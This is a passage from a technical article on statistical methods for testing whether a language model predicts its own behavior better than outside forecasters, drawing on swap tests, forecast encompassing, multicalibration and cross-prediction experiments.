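| U | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| T | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| A vague impression of U | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

A researcher who compared only scores would rank the model with the vague impression last, even though the model that uses T is the only one whose forecast adds nothing to the outsider's.

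We can calculate the last column more quickly. Let q be the best forecast from the public information alone, and r the best forecast from the public information and the self-forecast together. The added information, measured by the Brier score, is the average of (r − q)². When the self-forecast uses U, r is always 0.2 above or below q, so the average is 0.2² = 0.04. With the vague impression, the difference is always 0.1, so the average is 0.1² = 0.01.

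Comparing scores can also favor the model unfairly. Suppose an outsider sees T but doesn't know that it matters, and always forecasts 0.5. The outsider scores 0.25, and a model that uses only T beats them with 0.21. But the outsider already had T, and could have scored 0.21 without the model by using better statistics.

### The hypothesis to test

Let X be the public information, S the self-forecast and Y the outcome. The hypothesis that the model adds nothing is

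Y ⊥ S | X,

which means that, given X, the self-forecast is independent of the outcome. Among prompts that look the same to the outsider, the model complies equally often whatever it forecast. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the same as saying that r always equals q, so that the added information is zero. Statisticians call it the null hypothesis, and they reject it if the data would be very unlikely under it.

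Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, proposed this null hypothesis for human experts such as doctors. Rejecting it suggests that the expert could improve any algorithm that uses X, so a researcher doesn't have to choose a particular algorithm to compare against. In a simulated example, the expert responded crudely to everything but could see a factor that was unavailable to the algorithm. The algorithm's mean squared error was 1.33, and the expert's was 2.67, or 1.92 after the best linear correction. A test of the null hypothesis with 1,000 cases detected the expert's additional information in 94 percent of trials.

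For the test to be useful, X has to be what an outsider with limited computing power can extract from the prompt, such as a set of labels or a trained classifier's forecast. If X is the full text of the prompt, the null hypothesis is true for any model that makes its forecast and gives its response in separate conversations, because once the prompt is fixed, only rounding and separate random draws can change either of them. As before, an outsider with unlimited computing power has nothing to learn from a self-forecast.

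If X contains too little, a rejection is easy to get and is only weak evidence that the model has special insight into its own behavior. Suppose the model tends to refuse rude requests, and X includes whether the user gives a professional reason but not whether the request is rude. A self-forecast that reflects rudeness will add information to X, even though anyone could have noticed the rudeness by reading the prompt. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in college advising. Students who ask for help with their schedule are more likely to enroll the next semester, so an adviser's decision to recommend a schedule can predict enrollment even if the adviser has no special insight.

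Alur and colleagues also allow X to be a single algorithm's forecast. This makes the test much easier to carry out, but a rejection then shows only that the self-forecast adds information to that forecast. This could happen because the algorithm used its own information badly.

### Swapping forecasts between similar cases

Alur and colleagues test the null hypothesis with a method they call ExpertTest. Applied to self-prediction, it works as follows:

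1. Pair prompts that have the same public information, for example two prompts that both give a professional reason.
2. Compute the loss, such as the average squared difference between the self-forecasts and what the model did.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, exchange the two self-forecasts but leave the outcomes where they are. Compute the loss of this shuffled data set, and repeat the whole procedure, say, 1,000 times.
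4. Find the share of shuffled data sets that have a lower loss than the real one, breaking ties at random. This share is approximately the p-value.

If the null hypothesis is true and the paired prompts have identical X, either forecast was equally likely to be paired with either outcome. The real data set is then equivalent to a shuffled one, so its loss is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If the real loss is lower than nearly all the shuffled ones, the model must have distinguished prompts that look the same to the outsider. With K shuffled data sets, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less under the null hypothesis is at most 0.05 + 1/(K + 1).

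In the running example, suppose the self-forecast uses U and we form 100 pairs of prompts that match on T. In about 50 of them, the model gives the two prompts different forecasts. If the user gave a reason, the prompt with the higher forecast has a compliance probability of 0.9 and the other has 0.5. If the user gave no reason, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. Either way, there is a 45 percent chance that the model complies only with the prompt it gave the higher forecast, and a 5 percent chance that it complies only with the other. Swapping the two forecasts therefore raises the loss in 22 or 23 pairs, lowers it in two or three, and makes no difference in the rest. If the self-forecast used only T, the forecasts in each pair would be equal, so swapping them would never change the loss.

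Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to one of three emergency departments with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. They treated a physician's decision to hospitalize a patient as a forecast. The outcome was whether the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. X consisted of the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk.

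The physicians' decisions were less accurate than simple cutoffs on the risk score would have been. They hospitalized 86 percent of patients, although only about 42 percent had one of these outcomes, and their decisions were correct 55 percent of the time. Hospitalizing everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct 60 percent of the time and caught 98 percent of the serious cases, compared with the physicians' 99 percent. A cutoff of 7 would have been correct 79 percent of the time but missed about a quarter of the serious cases.

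Even so, the physicians knew something the score did not capture. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine inputs. Swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair increased the number of errors in 42 pairs, reduced it in two, and made no difference in the other 956. The p-value was below 0.001, the lowest possible with 1,000 shuffles. If each of the 44 swaps that mattered had been equally likely to increase or reduce errors, a split this uneven in the physicians' favor would occur less than once in a billion attempts.

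That is strong evidence that the physicians had additional information, but it doesn't show that they had much of it or that it was unavailable to a better algorithm. The risk score sorts blood tests and vital signs into a few ranges, so two patients it treats as identical can have different hemoglobin levels, and the physicians may have used the exact values. Alur and colleagues checked this by pairing patients on the original measurements. No two patients matched exactly, but in the 1,000 closest pairs, swapping still added errors in 36 cases and removed them in six.

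Another difficulty in the hospital study is that the decision to admit a patient may affect what happens next. Schechtman and colleagues faced a harder version of this problem when they applied the test to advising at Georgia State University. They prove that one cannot tell from data on actions and outcomes alone whether advisers chose the right students to help. Of the five kinds of advice that passed the test, three were associated with worse outcomes, perhaps because advisers offered them to students who were already in trouble.

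If a model forecasts its behavior and then acts in the same conversation, it may act to match its forecast. The forecast would then add information to the outsider's even if the model had no self-knowledge. Having the model forecast in one conversation and act in another avoids this.

### Using both forecasts in a regression

Economists have a simpler method, which they developed to compare forecasts of growth and inflation. They say that one forecast "encompasses" another if the second adds nothing useful to it. Let F be the outsider's forecast and S the self-forecast. The most flexible version of the test, which Fair and Shiller used, fits the equation

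Y = a + bF + cS + error

to past cases. If c is zero, the outsider's forecast encompasses the self-forecast. When the self-forecast uses U in the running example, a is −0.5 and b and c are both 1, so the combined forecast is F + S − 0.5. If both say 0.7, it is 0.9, and if they disagree, it is 0.5.

The test introduced in *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models* (Chong and Hendry, 1986) checks whether the model's forecast, S, can predict the outsider's error, Y − F. That error is whatever the outsider's forecast failed to capture, so the test shows whether the model's forecast captured some of it (The Economics Network, *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison*).

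Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, start from a weighted average of the two forecasts. If the best average puts all its weight on F, then F encompasses S. They found that the usual significance test for encompassing is unreliable when forecast errors are not normally distributed. Errors in forecasting yes-or-no outcomes are never normally distributed, so self-prediction studies need a version of the test that does not assume normality.

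Averaging can also waste information. In the example with U, the best weighted average gives each forecast half the weight. When both forecasters say 0.7, the average is also 0.7, but the true probability is 0.9. The combined forecast should be more confident than either one because each forecaster has a separate reason to expect compliance. Across the whole example, the average's Brier score is 0.19 instead of 0.17.

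*Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) shows that the three versions can disagree. In the paper's examples, the versions agreed when each forecaster made the best use of its own information, but not always when forecasters used it inefficiently. Suppose the outsider and the model both use only T, but the outsider is too cautious and says 0.6 with T and 0.4 without it, where the model says 0.7 and 0.3. The outsider's forecasts are too low by 0.1 with T and too high by 0.1 without it. The model's forecast predicts these errors, so the Chong–Hendry test finds added information where there is none. Recalibrating the outsider's forecasts first removes the problem.

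Probabilities are often better combined as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because the combined forecast then always stays between 0 and 1. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) uses this method in six comparisons, and in none of them did the benchmark recession forecast add significantly to the proposed one. In the running example, the best combination multiplies each forecaster's log-odds by about 1.3 and adds the results.

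All these regressions are designed to detect a self-forecast that shifts the prediction in the same direction in every case. If a high self-forecast was associated with more compliance when the user gave a reason and less when they did not, the two effects could cancel. A regression would need a term for the interaction between S and X to detect this pattern. The swap test with squared loss can also miss it.

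Researchers can also measure the added information directly by training one predictor on X and another on both X and S, then comparing their scores on new prompts. The prompts must be new because a predictor with more inputs will nearly always fit its training data better. Alur and colleagues mention this approach as a complement to their test. Unlike a p-value, it gives the size of the improvement, although a weak learning method could miss some of it.

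Combining forecasts usually requires records of the outcomes, but Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, study how well it can be done without them. They assume that the experts are calibrated, and that we know how common each kind of case is and what each expert forecasts for it. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of case. One expert forecasts 0.3 for kinds 1 and 2, and 0.7 for kind 3. Another forecasts 0.1 for kind 1, and 0.6 for kinds 2 and 3. Because both are calibrated, the event happens in 10% of kind 1 cases and in 30% of kinds 1 and 2 together, so it must happen in 50% of kind 2 cases. The combined forecasts for the three kinds are therefore 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, with a Brier score of about 0.183, compared with 0.21 and 0.19 for the two experts.

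Tang and Zhang give an efficient algorithm for finding a combined forecaster that is calibrated and that no other forecaster built from the same information can improve on for every decision. The algorithm relies on randomized forecasts. If the combined forecaster must always give the same forecast for the same kind of case, even deciding whether an improvement exists is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on all large problems.

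This doesn't help with the running example because, as with the two advertising platforms, more than one set of probabilities fits both forecasts (0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0 would also fit). We therefore have to run the model.

### When prompts do not match exactly

The swap test's reliability depends on how closely its pairs match on X. Exact matches are easy to find when X is a single yes-or-no feature, but there may be none when X is a long list of measurements or the numbers a classifier uses to represent a text.

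Alur and colleagues used a simulation to show how the test can give false positives. They generated 500 cases, each with three numerical features. The outcome and the expert's forecast were each the sum of the features plus separate random noise, so the expert had no information beyond the features. At a threshold of 0.05, the test should have given a false positive in about 5 percent of trials, but it gave one in every trial when they used all 250 possible pairs. This happened because the paired cases were similar but not identical, and in each pair the case with the larger sum tended to have both the higher forecast and the higher outcome.

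They also show that with L pairs, the false positive rate can rise by up to 1 − (1 − ε)^L, where ε is the largest amount by which the true chance of a swap differs from one half in any pair. For 100 pairs and an ε of 0.001, this is about 0.095, enough to raise a 5 percent false positive rate to nearly 15 percent. Using only the closest pairs reduces this risk but shrinks the sample. Collecting more data also reduces it, but slowly if there are many features. Halving the typical distance between paired cases takes about eight times as many cases with three features, and about 500 times as many with nine.

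No test can avoid this problem entirely. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) consider tests whose false positive rate is at most 5 percent for every possible distribution of the data. They prove that if X is continuous and we assume nothing else about it, such a test detects any real dependence at most 5 percent of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random. This is because S and Y could both depend on very fine details of X, such as its twentieth decimal place, and no finite sample can distinguish this from a dependence that X does not explain. This is plausible for language models, since a small change in wording can alter both what a model does and what it predicts.

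*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) extends the result to the weaker and more common requirement that, for each distribution, the false positive rate approaches 5 percent as the sample grows. Even then, no test is guaranteed to eventually detect every dependence. But tests can do better than chance against all of them, and can detect all those above a chosen strength.

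Researchers therefore have to assume something. The options include:

- **X has a limited number of values.** They can then test each value separately and combine the results. Rounding a classifier's forecasts to the nearest 0.1 does not achieve this for the original forecasts, because a self-forecast may still reflect differences that the rounding removed.
- **The distribution of S given X is known.** They can then draw artificial self-forecasts from it and see whether the real ones predict better. A researcher could try to learn this distribution by recording many self-forecasts, but errors in it can cause false positives.
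- **S and Y depend on X in a way that a regression can learn.** Shah and Peters suggest predicting both the self-forecast and the outcome from X, and then testing whether the two sets of errors are correlated. Any regression method will do if the product of its two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of cases.
- **The outcome becomes more likely as the outside forecast rises.** Hore, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity*, use an assumption of this kind to build a swap test that does not need exact matches.

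Shah and Peters' method is practical for text because the regressions can be large trained models. It requires an outsider who can predict both what the model will say about itself and what it will do. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) finds that, for a popular family of tests, false positives come entirely from errors in estimating how the variables depend on X. So an outsider who predicts poorly can make a model appear to have information it does not have.

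Hore and colleagues' idea suits self-prediction particularly well. The test uses pairs of prompts where the outsider thinks the model is at least as likely to comply with prompt B as with prompt A, while the model gives A the higher probability. If the self-forecast adds nothing and the outsider's ranking is right on average, the model will comply with B at least as often as with A. If it complies with A significantly more often, the self-forecast must contain information that the outside forecast lacks. The outside forecasts in a pair need not be equal, because any difference between them makes it harder for the model to show that its forecast adds something. As long as the outsider's ranking is right on average, the false positive rate stays below the chosen level for any sample size.

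### How many prompts?

A swap affects the loss only if both the forecasts and the outcomes in a pair differ. We can call these pairs informative. Let w be the share of informative pairs in which the model gave the higher forecast to the prompt it complied with. Under the null hypothesis, w is one half. To detect a larger w in 80 percent of experiments, with a false positive rate of 5 percent, requires about

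m = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(w(1 − w))) / (w − 0.5)]²

informative pairs.

For the model with the vague impression of U, we pair prompts at random among those that match on T. The model's forecasts differ in half of the pairs. In that half, the compliance probabilities are either 0.8 and 0.6 or 0.4 and 0.2. In both cases, the model complies with only the higher-forecast prompt 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 percent of the time, and with only the lower-forecast prompt 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 percent of the time. So 44 percent of the pairs with different forecasts are informative, or 22 percent of all pairs, and w is 0.32/0.44 = 0.727. The formula gives 28 informative pairs, which requires about 127 pairs in total, or roughly 250 prompts.

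| How often the model is right about U | Added information | Informative pairs needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.04 | 8 | about 60 |
| 75% | 0.01 | 28 | about 250 |
| 60% | 0.0016 | 171 | about 1,600 |

Alur and colleagues' simulations agree with the formula. With 150 informative pairs, their test had about 80 percent power to detect an expert who ranked 60 percent of them correctly. The formula gives 152 pairs for the same power.

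Researchers can use a smaller sample if they choose the pairs after seeing the self-forecasts but before seeing the outcomes. Pairing only prompts with different self-forecasts would halve the numbers in the last column. Rare behavior requires a larger sample. If a model does something harmful in 1 percent of runs, fewer than 2 percent of random pairs have different outcomes, so the test may need thousands of prompts to detect even a strong signal. Schechtman and colleagues had this problem with student enrollment, because most students stayed from one semester to the next.

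Running the same prompts again adds less information than running new ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes standard errors too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured this problem for language models. In the running example, suppose a researcher runs 100 random prompts ten times each to estimate how often the model complies. If all 1,000 runs were independent, the standard error would be 0.016. But the runs share only 100 prompts, and the model nearly always complies with some of them and nearly always refuses others. The true standard error is therefore 0.031, about what 260 independent runs would give.

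The same applies to prompts that a researcher makes by filling in a template or rewording one request. If a model happens to be right about the original request, it will probably be right about most of the variations too. A swap test should therefore average the results within each group of related prompts and swap the forecasts for whole groups, so that the sample size is the number of groups.

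## Which outsiders must be ruled out?

A self-forecast can add information to an outsider's forecast merely because the outsider reads the text badly. Suppose the self-forecast in the running example depends only on whether the user gives a professional reason (feature T). It is then 0.7 or 0.3, with a Brier score of 0.21. If the outsider looks for T with a crude keyword search that is right 75 percent of the time, its forecast is 0.6 or 0.4 and its score is 0.24, as with the model's vague impression of U.

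Someone who had both forecasts would ignore the outsider's and score 0.21, so the self-forecast adds 0.03. That is nearly as much as the 0.04 it added when it reflected the model's own trained inclination (feature U). ExpertTest, the swap test described above, would detect this improvement in 80 percent of experiments with only about 100 prompts. The result would be correct, since this outsider lacks information that the self-forecast contains, but a person who read the prompts carefully would learn nothing from the self-forecast.

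A larger sample makes this false positive more likely. Using several outsiders helps if at least one of them interprets the evidence well, which is why *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares models' explanations of their own behavior with those of several other models, some of them stronger. One good outsider can remove an apparent advantage. When Blandfort and Pawar gave an outside model the same records of past behavior, it predicted the models' behavior better than they did themselves (an average correlation of 0.28 versus 0.19). But beating weak outsiders, however many, doesn't establish that the model has privileged information. To establish that, a researcher needs to rule out a whole class of outsiders at once.

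### Calibration within every group

Research on fairness offers a way to do this. A bank might give everyone in a poor community the same forecast, the community's average repayment rate. This forecast is calibrated for the community but too low for the members who are good credit risks. To prevent this, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires a forecast to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, and there may be a great many of them, such as all groups defined by combining four attributes.

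We can describe each group by a test function c, which is 1 for prompts in the group and 0 for all others. Let X be the public information, p(X) the outsider's forecast and Y the outcome. The outsider is multicalibrated for a class C of test functions, up to an error of ε, if

|E[c(X)(Y − p(X)) | p(X) = v]| ≤ ε

for every c in C and every forecast v. In words, we take all the prompts with the same forecast, add up the outsider's errors on those that belong to the group, and divide by the number of prompts with that forecast. If C contains only the function that is always 1, this is ordinary calibration.

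This version of the formula follows *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2024). The formula gives small groups little weight, because a large error on 1 percent of the prompts barely changes the average. The original definition is stricter about small groups because it limits the average error within each group, although it exempts a small share of each group's members.

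Checking each forecast value separately is important because a check of the overall average would miss errors that cancel across prompts. An outsider makes such errors by forecasting 0.6 where the true probability is 0.7 and 0.4 where it is 0.3.

An outsider must also have been able to identify the groups from the public information. After seeing the outcomes, anyone can assemble a set of prompts on which the outsider underestimated the chance of compliance, by picking those with which the model complied. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues ask how an auditor who finds such a set can tell whether the forecaster was careless or the members were lucky. They hold the forecaster responsible for every group that a chosen kind of computation could have picked out beforehand, and for no others.

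Suppose the model complies with half of the prompts for which the outsider forecasts 0.7 at a rate of 0.9, and with the other half at a rate of 0.5. The forecast is calibrated, but if c picks out the half with the higher rate, the left side of the formula over these prompts is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.1. Forecasting 0.9 for one half and 0.5 for the other would lower the Brier score on these prompts from 0.21 to 0.17.

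If c is a function of the text, such as a list of subjects on which the model has often helped, the outsider has missed public information. If no test function in the class separates the halves but the self-forecast does, we have evidence of privileged information relative to that class. The self-forecast may improve on the outsider's original forecast by the same amount in both cases, so a researcher has to correct the outsider's mistakes before testing the model.

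### Repairing the outsider

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a simple algorithm for making these corrections. Adapted to our problem, it works as follows:

1. Start with a forecast of 0.5 for every prompt.
2. Sort the forecasts into narrow ranges. For each group in the class and each range, compare the average forecast with how often the model complied, skipping combinations that contain very few prompts.
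3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift the forecasts for those prompts by the difference.
4. Repeat until no group needs a correction.

In the running example, suppose the class has tests for a professional reason and for the subjects the model is inclined to help with, taken from a record of its past refusals. The starting Brier score is 0.25.

| Repair | Prompts | Old forecast | New forecast | Brier score afterwards |
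|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional reason (50%) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| 2 | No professional reason (50%) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 3 | Forecast of 0.7, favored subject (25%) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 4 | All others with a forecast of 0.7 (25%) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 5 | Forecast of 0.3, favored subject (25%) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 6 | All others with a forecast of 0.3 (25%) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

If the class contained only the test for a professional reason, the algorithm would stop after two repairs, and a self-forecast based on U would add 0.04. With the test for subjects, the algorithm makes all six repairs and the same self-forecast adds nothing, so U is no longer privileged.

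The algorithm must eventually stop because every repair lowers the Brier score. Shifting the forecasts by d for a share w of the prompts lowers it by wd², provided d is the average error. If we repair only errors of at least 0.05 that affect at least 5 percent of the prompts, each repair lowers the score by at least 0.000125. The score starts at 0.25 and cannot fall below zero, so the algorithm makes at most 2,000 repairs.

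Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the same procedure can start from any forecaster, such as a large neural network, instead of from 0.5, and that the forecaster will lose almost no accuracy. If the repairs change its forecasts a lot, they make it more accurate. A researcher can therefore repair the best outside forecaster available.

Chance errors complicate this in practice. With 100 test functions and ten ranges of forecasts, there are 1,000 averages to check, and about 50 of them will look wrong at the 5 percent level even if the outsider is perfect. The groups also change with every repair, because they depend on the current forecasts, so repeated checks on the same data can make the algorithm fit noise. Using new prompts for each repair would avoid this but would require many prompts. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce the number needed with methods from privacy research, which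 limit how much any individual case can affect the algorithm.

Finding the groups that need repair can also be difficult. The algorithm can check a short list one by one, but not every function that a neural network could compute. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the search is about as hard as the standard learning-theory problem of finding a rule that does slightly better than chance whenever the class being searched contains a good one. That problem has no known efficient general method. If a researcher trains a classifier to look for the outsider's mistakes and it finds none, this rules out only the patterns that such training can find.

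### Groups that no outsider in the class can split

After the repairs, prompts with the same forecast form a group within which the class has nothing more to offer. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use such groups to test whether human experts know more than algorithms. They call a group S indistinguishable, up to an error of α, if every predictor f in the class satisfies

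|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α.

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. The condition therefore means that, within the group, the event happens about as often when f's prediction is high as when it is low. A multicalibrated partition divides all cases into such groups. The cases in a group need not resemble each other, so there can be far fewer groups than if every measurement had to match.

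The test computes the covariance between the expert's forecast and the outcome within each group. If it is clearly not zero, the expert is distinguishing cases that look alike to every predictor in the class. In the false positive at the start of this section, a class with an exact test for a professional reason would split the keyword searcher's groups into prompts with a reason and prompts without one. The self-forecast never varies within each new group, so its covariance with the outcome is zero.

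Alur and colleagues also prove that the covariance puts a lower limit on how useful the expert is. Within each group, a straight line fitted to predict the outcome from the expert's forecast has a mean squared error at least 4Cov(Y, S)² − 2α lower than that of any predictor in the class, where S is now the expert's forecast. For example, on the prompts with a professional reason, a model that answers 1 or 0 according to U complies at a rate of 0.9 when it answers 1 and 0.5 when it answers 0, so the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. If α is zero, the improvement is at least 0.04, which equals the added information we found before.

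If the model's forecasts are 0.7 and 0.3 instead, the covariance is only 0.04 and the guaranteed improvement is 0.0064, although the forecasts are just as informative. The covariance depends on how far apart the forecasts are, so it is not a valid way to compare how much two forecasters know. The squared covariance divided by the variance of the forecasts is 0.04 in both cases.

When the predictors in the class give only yes-or-no answers, the test supports a stronger conclusion. Suppose that in every group, some predictor in the class accounts for the expert's signal, meaning that the expert's forecast is independent of the outcome once we know that predictor's answer. Then the covariance can't be more than √(α/2) in any group. A larger covariance proves that no predictor in the class accounts for the expert's signal. For a covariance of 0.04 to prove this, α must be below 0.0032, so the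 groups must be very close to indistinguishable.

### Tests on human experts

Alur and colleagues first compared three radiologists with eight algorithms from a public competition, trained on more than 224,000 chest X-rays. The task was to recognize a partly or fully collapsed lung in 500 other X-rays. The majority opinion of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Overall, the three radiologists and the algorithms did not differ significantly in accuracy.

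They then used the algorithms' yes-or-no answers to divide the X-rays into two groups. In one group of 148 X-rays, 29.6 percent of the total, all eight algorithms said that the lung had collapsed. Their answers there cannot separate sick patients from healthy ones, but the radiologists' answers could:

| Forecaster | Collapsed lungs recognized | Healthy lungs recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight algorithms | 100% | 0% |
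| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% |

The two percentages add up to between 112 and 127 for the radiologists, compared with about 100 for someone guessing at random. Two of the other four conditions studied gave similar results, and the sample was too small to be sure about the remaining two.

The radiologists saw the same X-rays as the algorithms and had no other information about the patients. Their advantage came from interpreting the images differently, and a better algorithm might have matched it. Even these eight algorithms might have done better if patients had been grouped by the algorithms' numerical scores, which could differ between two patients who both receive a "yes". The radiologists may also have benefited because five of their colleagues supplied the correct answers, and they could share those colleagues' habits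 of judgment.

In another experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had just attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. Their guesses were compared with all decision trees with up to five levels of questions, rather than a few fixed algorithms. The trees used 33 features of the photographs, such as the number of people, their ages and whether they were smiling. There are infinitely many such trees, so Alur and colleagues used an algorithm that keeps improving a forecast until no tree can substantially reduce its error among cases with similar forecasts. The resulting forecasts were right 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for the best of four sets of participants. The test cases fell into three groups of about 260 to 310 photographs, and within each group the guesses of all four sets of participants were still correlated with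 the truth.

Unlike the radiologists, these participants had information that the competing algorithms lacked, since the 33 features leave out most of what is in a photograph. But the photographs were available, so a program that analyzed them directly might have found the same clues. Neither experiment shows that people had information unavailable to any algorithm. Alur and colleagues also could not confirm that their groups were indistinguishable to every tree.

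### What a richer class costs

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Alur, Laine and colleagues show how the choice of class affects what a test can establish. They returned to the 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract and grouped them in three ways.

| Patients in a group share | Number of groups | What a remaining signal from physicians would rule out |
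|---|---|---|
| The same risk score | One for each score | That the score captures everything the physicians know |
| A similar forecast, which no shallow decision tree can improve | 7 | That any such tree does |
| All nine inputs to the score | 669 | That any algorithm using those inputs does |

Grouping patients by all nine inputs would support the strongest conclusion, but the 2,893 patients used for this analysis would form groups of only about four on average, too few to tell in which groups the physicians' judgment helps. The trees, which had up to three levels of questions, produced groups with enough patients, and the physicians' decisions remained correlated with the outcomes. The physicians hospitalized everyone in the group at highest risk, so their decisions could not add any information there.

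Adding the physicians' decisions gave a small benefit across all patients. On 724 new patients, predicting each group's average outcome gave a mean squared error of 0.1442. Adding the decisions reduced this to 0.1362, but the improvement was not significant. The 95 percent intervals for the two errors overlap widely, although an interval for their difference, calculated on the same patients, would probably have been narrower.

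Researchers have now worked out roughly how many cases multicalibration requires. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), reducing the average calibration error to ε in every group takes on the order of 1/ε³ cases in the worst case, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many cases instead of four. The number of groups matters much less. The requirement grows only with its logarithm, so going from a thousand groups to a million roughly doubles the number of cases. (If the number of groups is small and fixed, 1/ε² is enough, because a forecaster can estimate the frequency separately for every combination of groups.)

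In self-prediction, each case is a run of the model. An outsider trained on records of too few runs cannot learn the patterns that forecasters in its class can capture, so the self-forecast appears to add more than it should. A researcher can check for this by training the outsider on a quarter, half and then all of the records. If the model's advantage is still shrinking at the end, the outsider has not yet learned everything it could.

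### Information or computation?

If a model predicts its own behavior better than a rich class of outsiders, the outsiders may have lacked either information or computation, and the result does not show which. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) explains that a forecaster's large squared error may mean that the outcomes are random, or that they are fully determined by a process too complex for the class of predictors to capture.

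If an outsider is perfectly multicalibrated, we could replace every real outcome with the toss of a coin weighted by the outsider's forecast, and an observer could not use any test function in the class to tell the tosses from the real outcomes. This is true even for a model at temperature 0, whose behavior involves no chance.

Suppose the prompt fully determines some behavior, such as whether the model refuses, and the prompts are divided into groups that are multicalibrated for some class of functions. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that if the model refuses 30 percent of the prompts in a large enough group, that group contains a set of at least 60 percent of its prompts on which no function in the class does much better than guessing. So even a very good outsider who has all the information that determines a model's behavior can find much of that behavior unpredictable.

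With human experts, a researcher can sometimes rule out computation as the explanation. Alur and colleagues suggest choosing a class rich enough to include every rule the expert could apply to the data. Any remaining signal must then come from information outside the data, such as something a physician noticed while examining the patient.

This does not work for a language model that sees only the prompt. If the class includes everything a network of the model's size can compute, it also includes the model's self-forecast at temperature 0 (apart from rounding). The self-forecast then cannot add anything to a forecast that is multicalibrated for the class. The outsider's difficulty is finding the right function among all the possible ones, so a useful class should contain only what an outsider can learn with a specified kind of predictor, number of records of the model's behavior, and amount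 of computing power for training and prediction.

Researchers can then vary these limits separately. If a larger outsider with the same records catches up with the model, the model's advantage was computational. If an outsider catches up only after seeing more of the model's behavior, it lacked information about the model. If neither change is enough, the model has an advantage over a wider class of outsiders than before, but researchers still can't tell whether that advantage comes from computation or information.

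## Do models predict their own answers better than other models trained on the same data?

In self-prediction research, the outsider is usually a second language model trained on records of the first model's behavior. If both models train on the same records and the first still predicts itself better, its advantage can't come from the records alone. The best-known version of this test, called cross-prediction, comes from Binder and colleagues. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (here "Llama 70B"), and found a clear advantage for most of these models. Later studies, which used other behaviors and other outsiders, have had conflicting results.

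### Training a model to predict itself

Binder and colleagues built their hypothetical questions from twelve datasets on which different models tend to give different answers. They used six for training and the other six for testing.

| Training | Testing |
|---|---|
| Complete a sentence from Wikipedia | Complete a sentence from a story |
| Name the next country in a sequence | Name the next animal in a sequence |
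| Name the next color in a sequence | Give the next word in a sequence |
| Choose whether to pursue wealth | Choose between short-term gains and long-term consequences |
| Choose whether to pursue power | Choose between saving oneself and helping others |
| School science questions (ARC) | Questions from many academic subjects (MMLU) |

The researchers first ran each model at temperature 0 and recorded a property of its answer, such as its second character, its first word, or whether it was the wealth-seeking option. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on about 30,000 hypothetical questions paired with the correct property. The model had to reply immediately because reasoning in writing would have made the task much easier. For example, it could have written "lion" and then read off the second character, "i".

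The baseline was to always guess the model's most common answer for the given dataset and property. Before fine-tuning, the models were about as accurate as this baseline. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the held-out datasets from 32.6 to 49.4 percent for GPT-4o, from 26.4 to 48.5 percent for Llama 70B, and from 16.3 to 37.3 percent for GPT-3.5. Some of this improvement came from learning to answer at all. Before fine-tuning, the models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer.

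Accuracy also varied widely around the averages, depending on the property predicted. The trained GPT-4o was right 92 percent of the time about whether its answer would be among certain options, 50 percent about the answer's second character, and 9 percent about its third word, which was no better than the baseline.

### Adding a second model

To test whether this ability relied on privileged access, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the first model's behavior, with the same number and mix of examples. Fine-tuning had slightly changed the first model's answers, so they trained the second model on answers from the fine-tuned version.

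| Model whose behavior is predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
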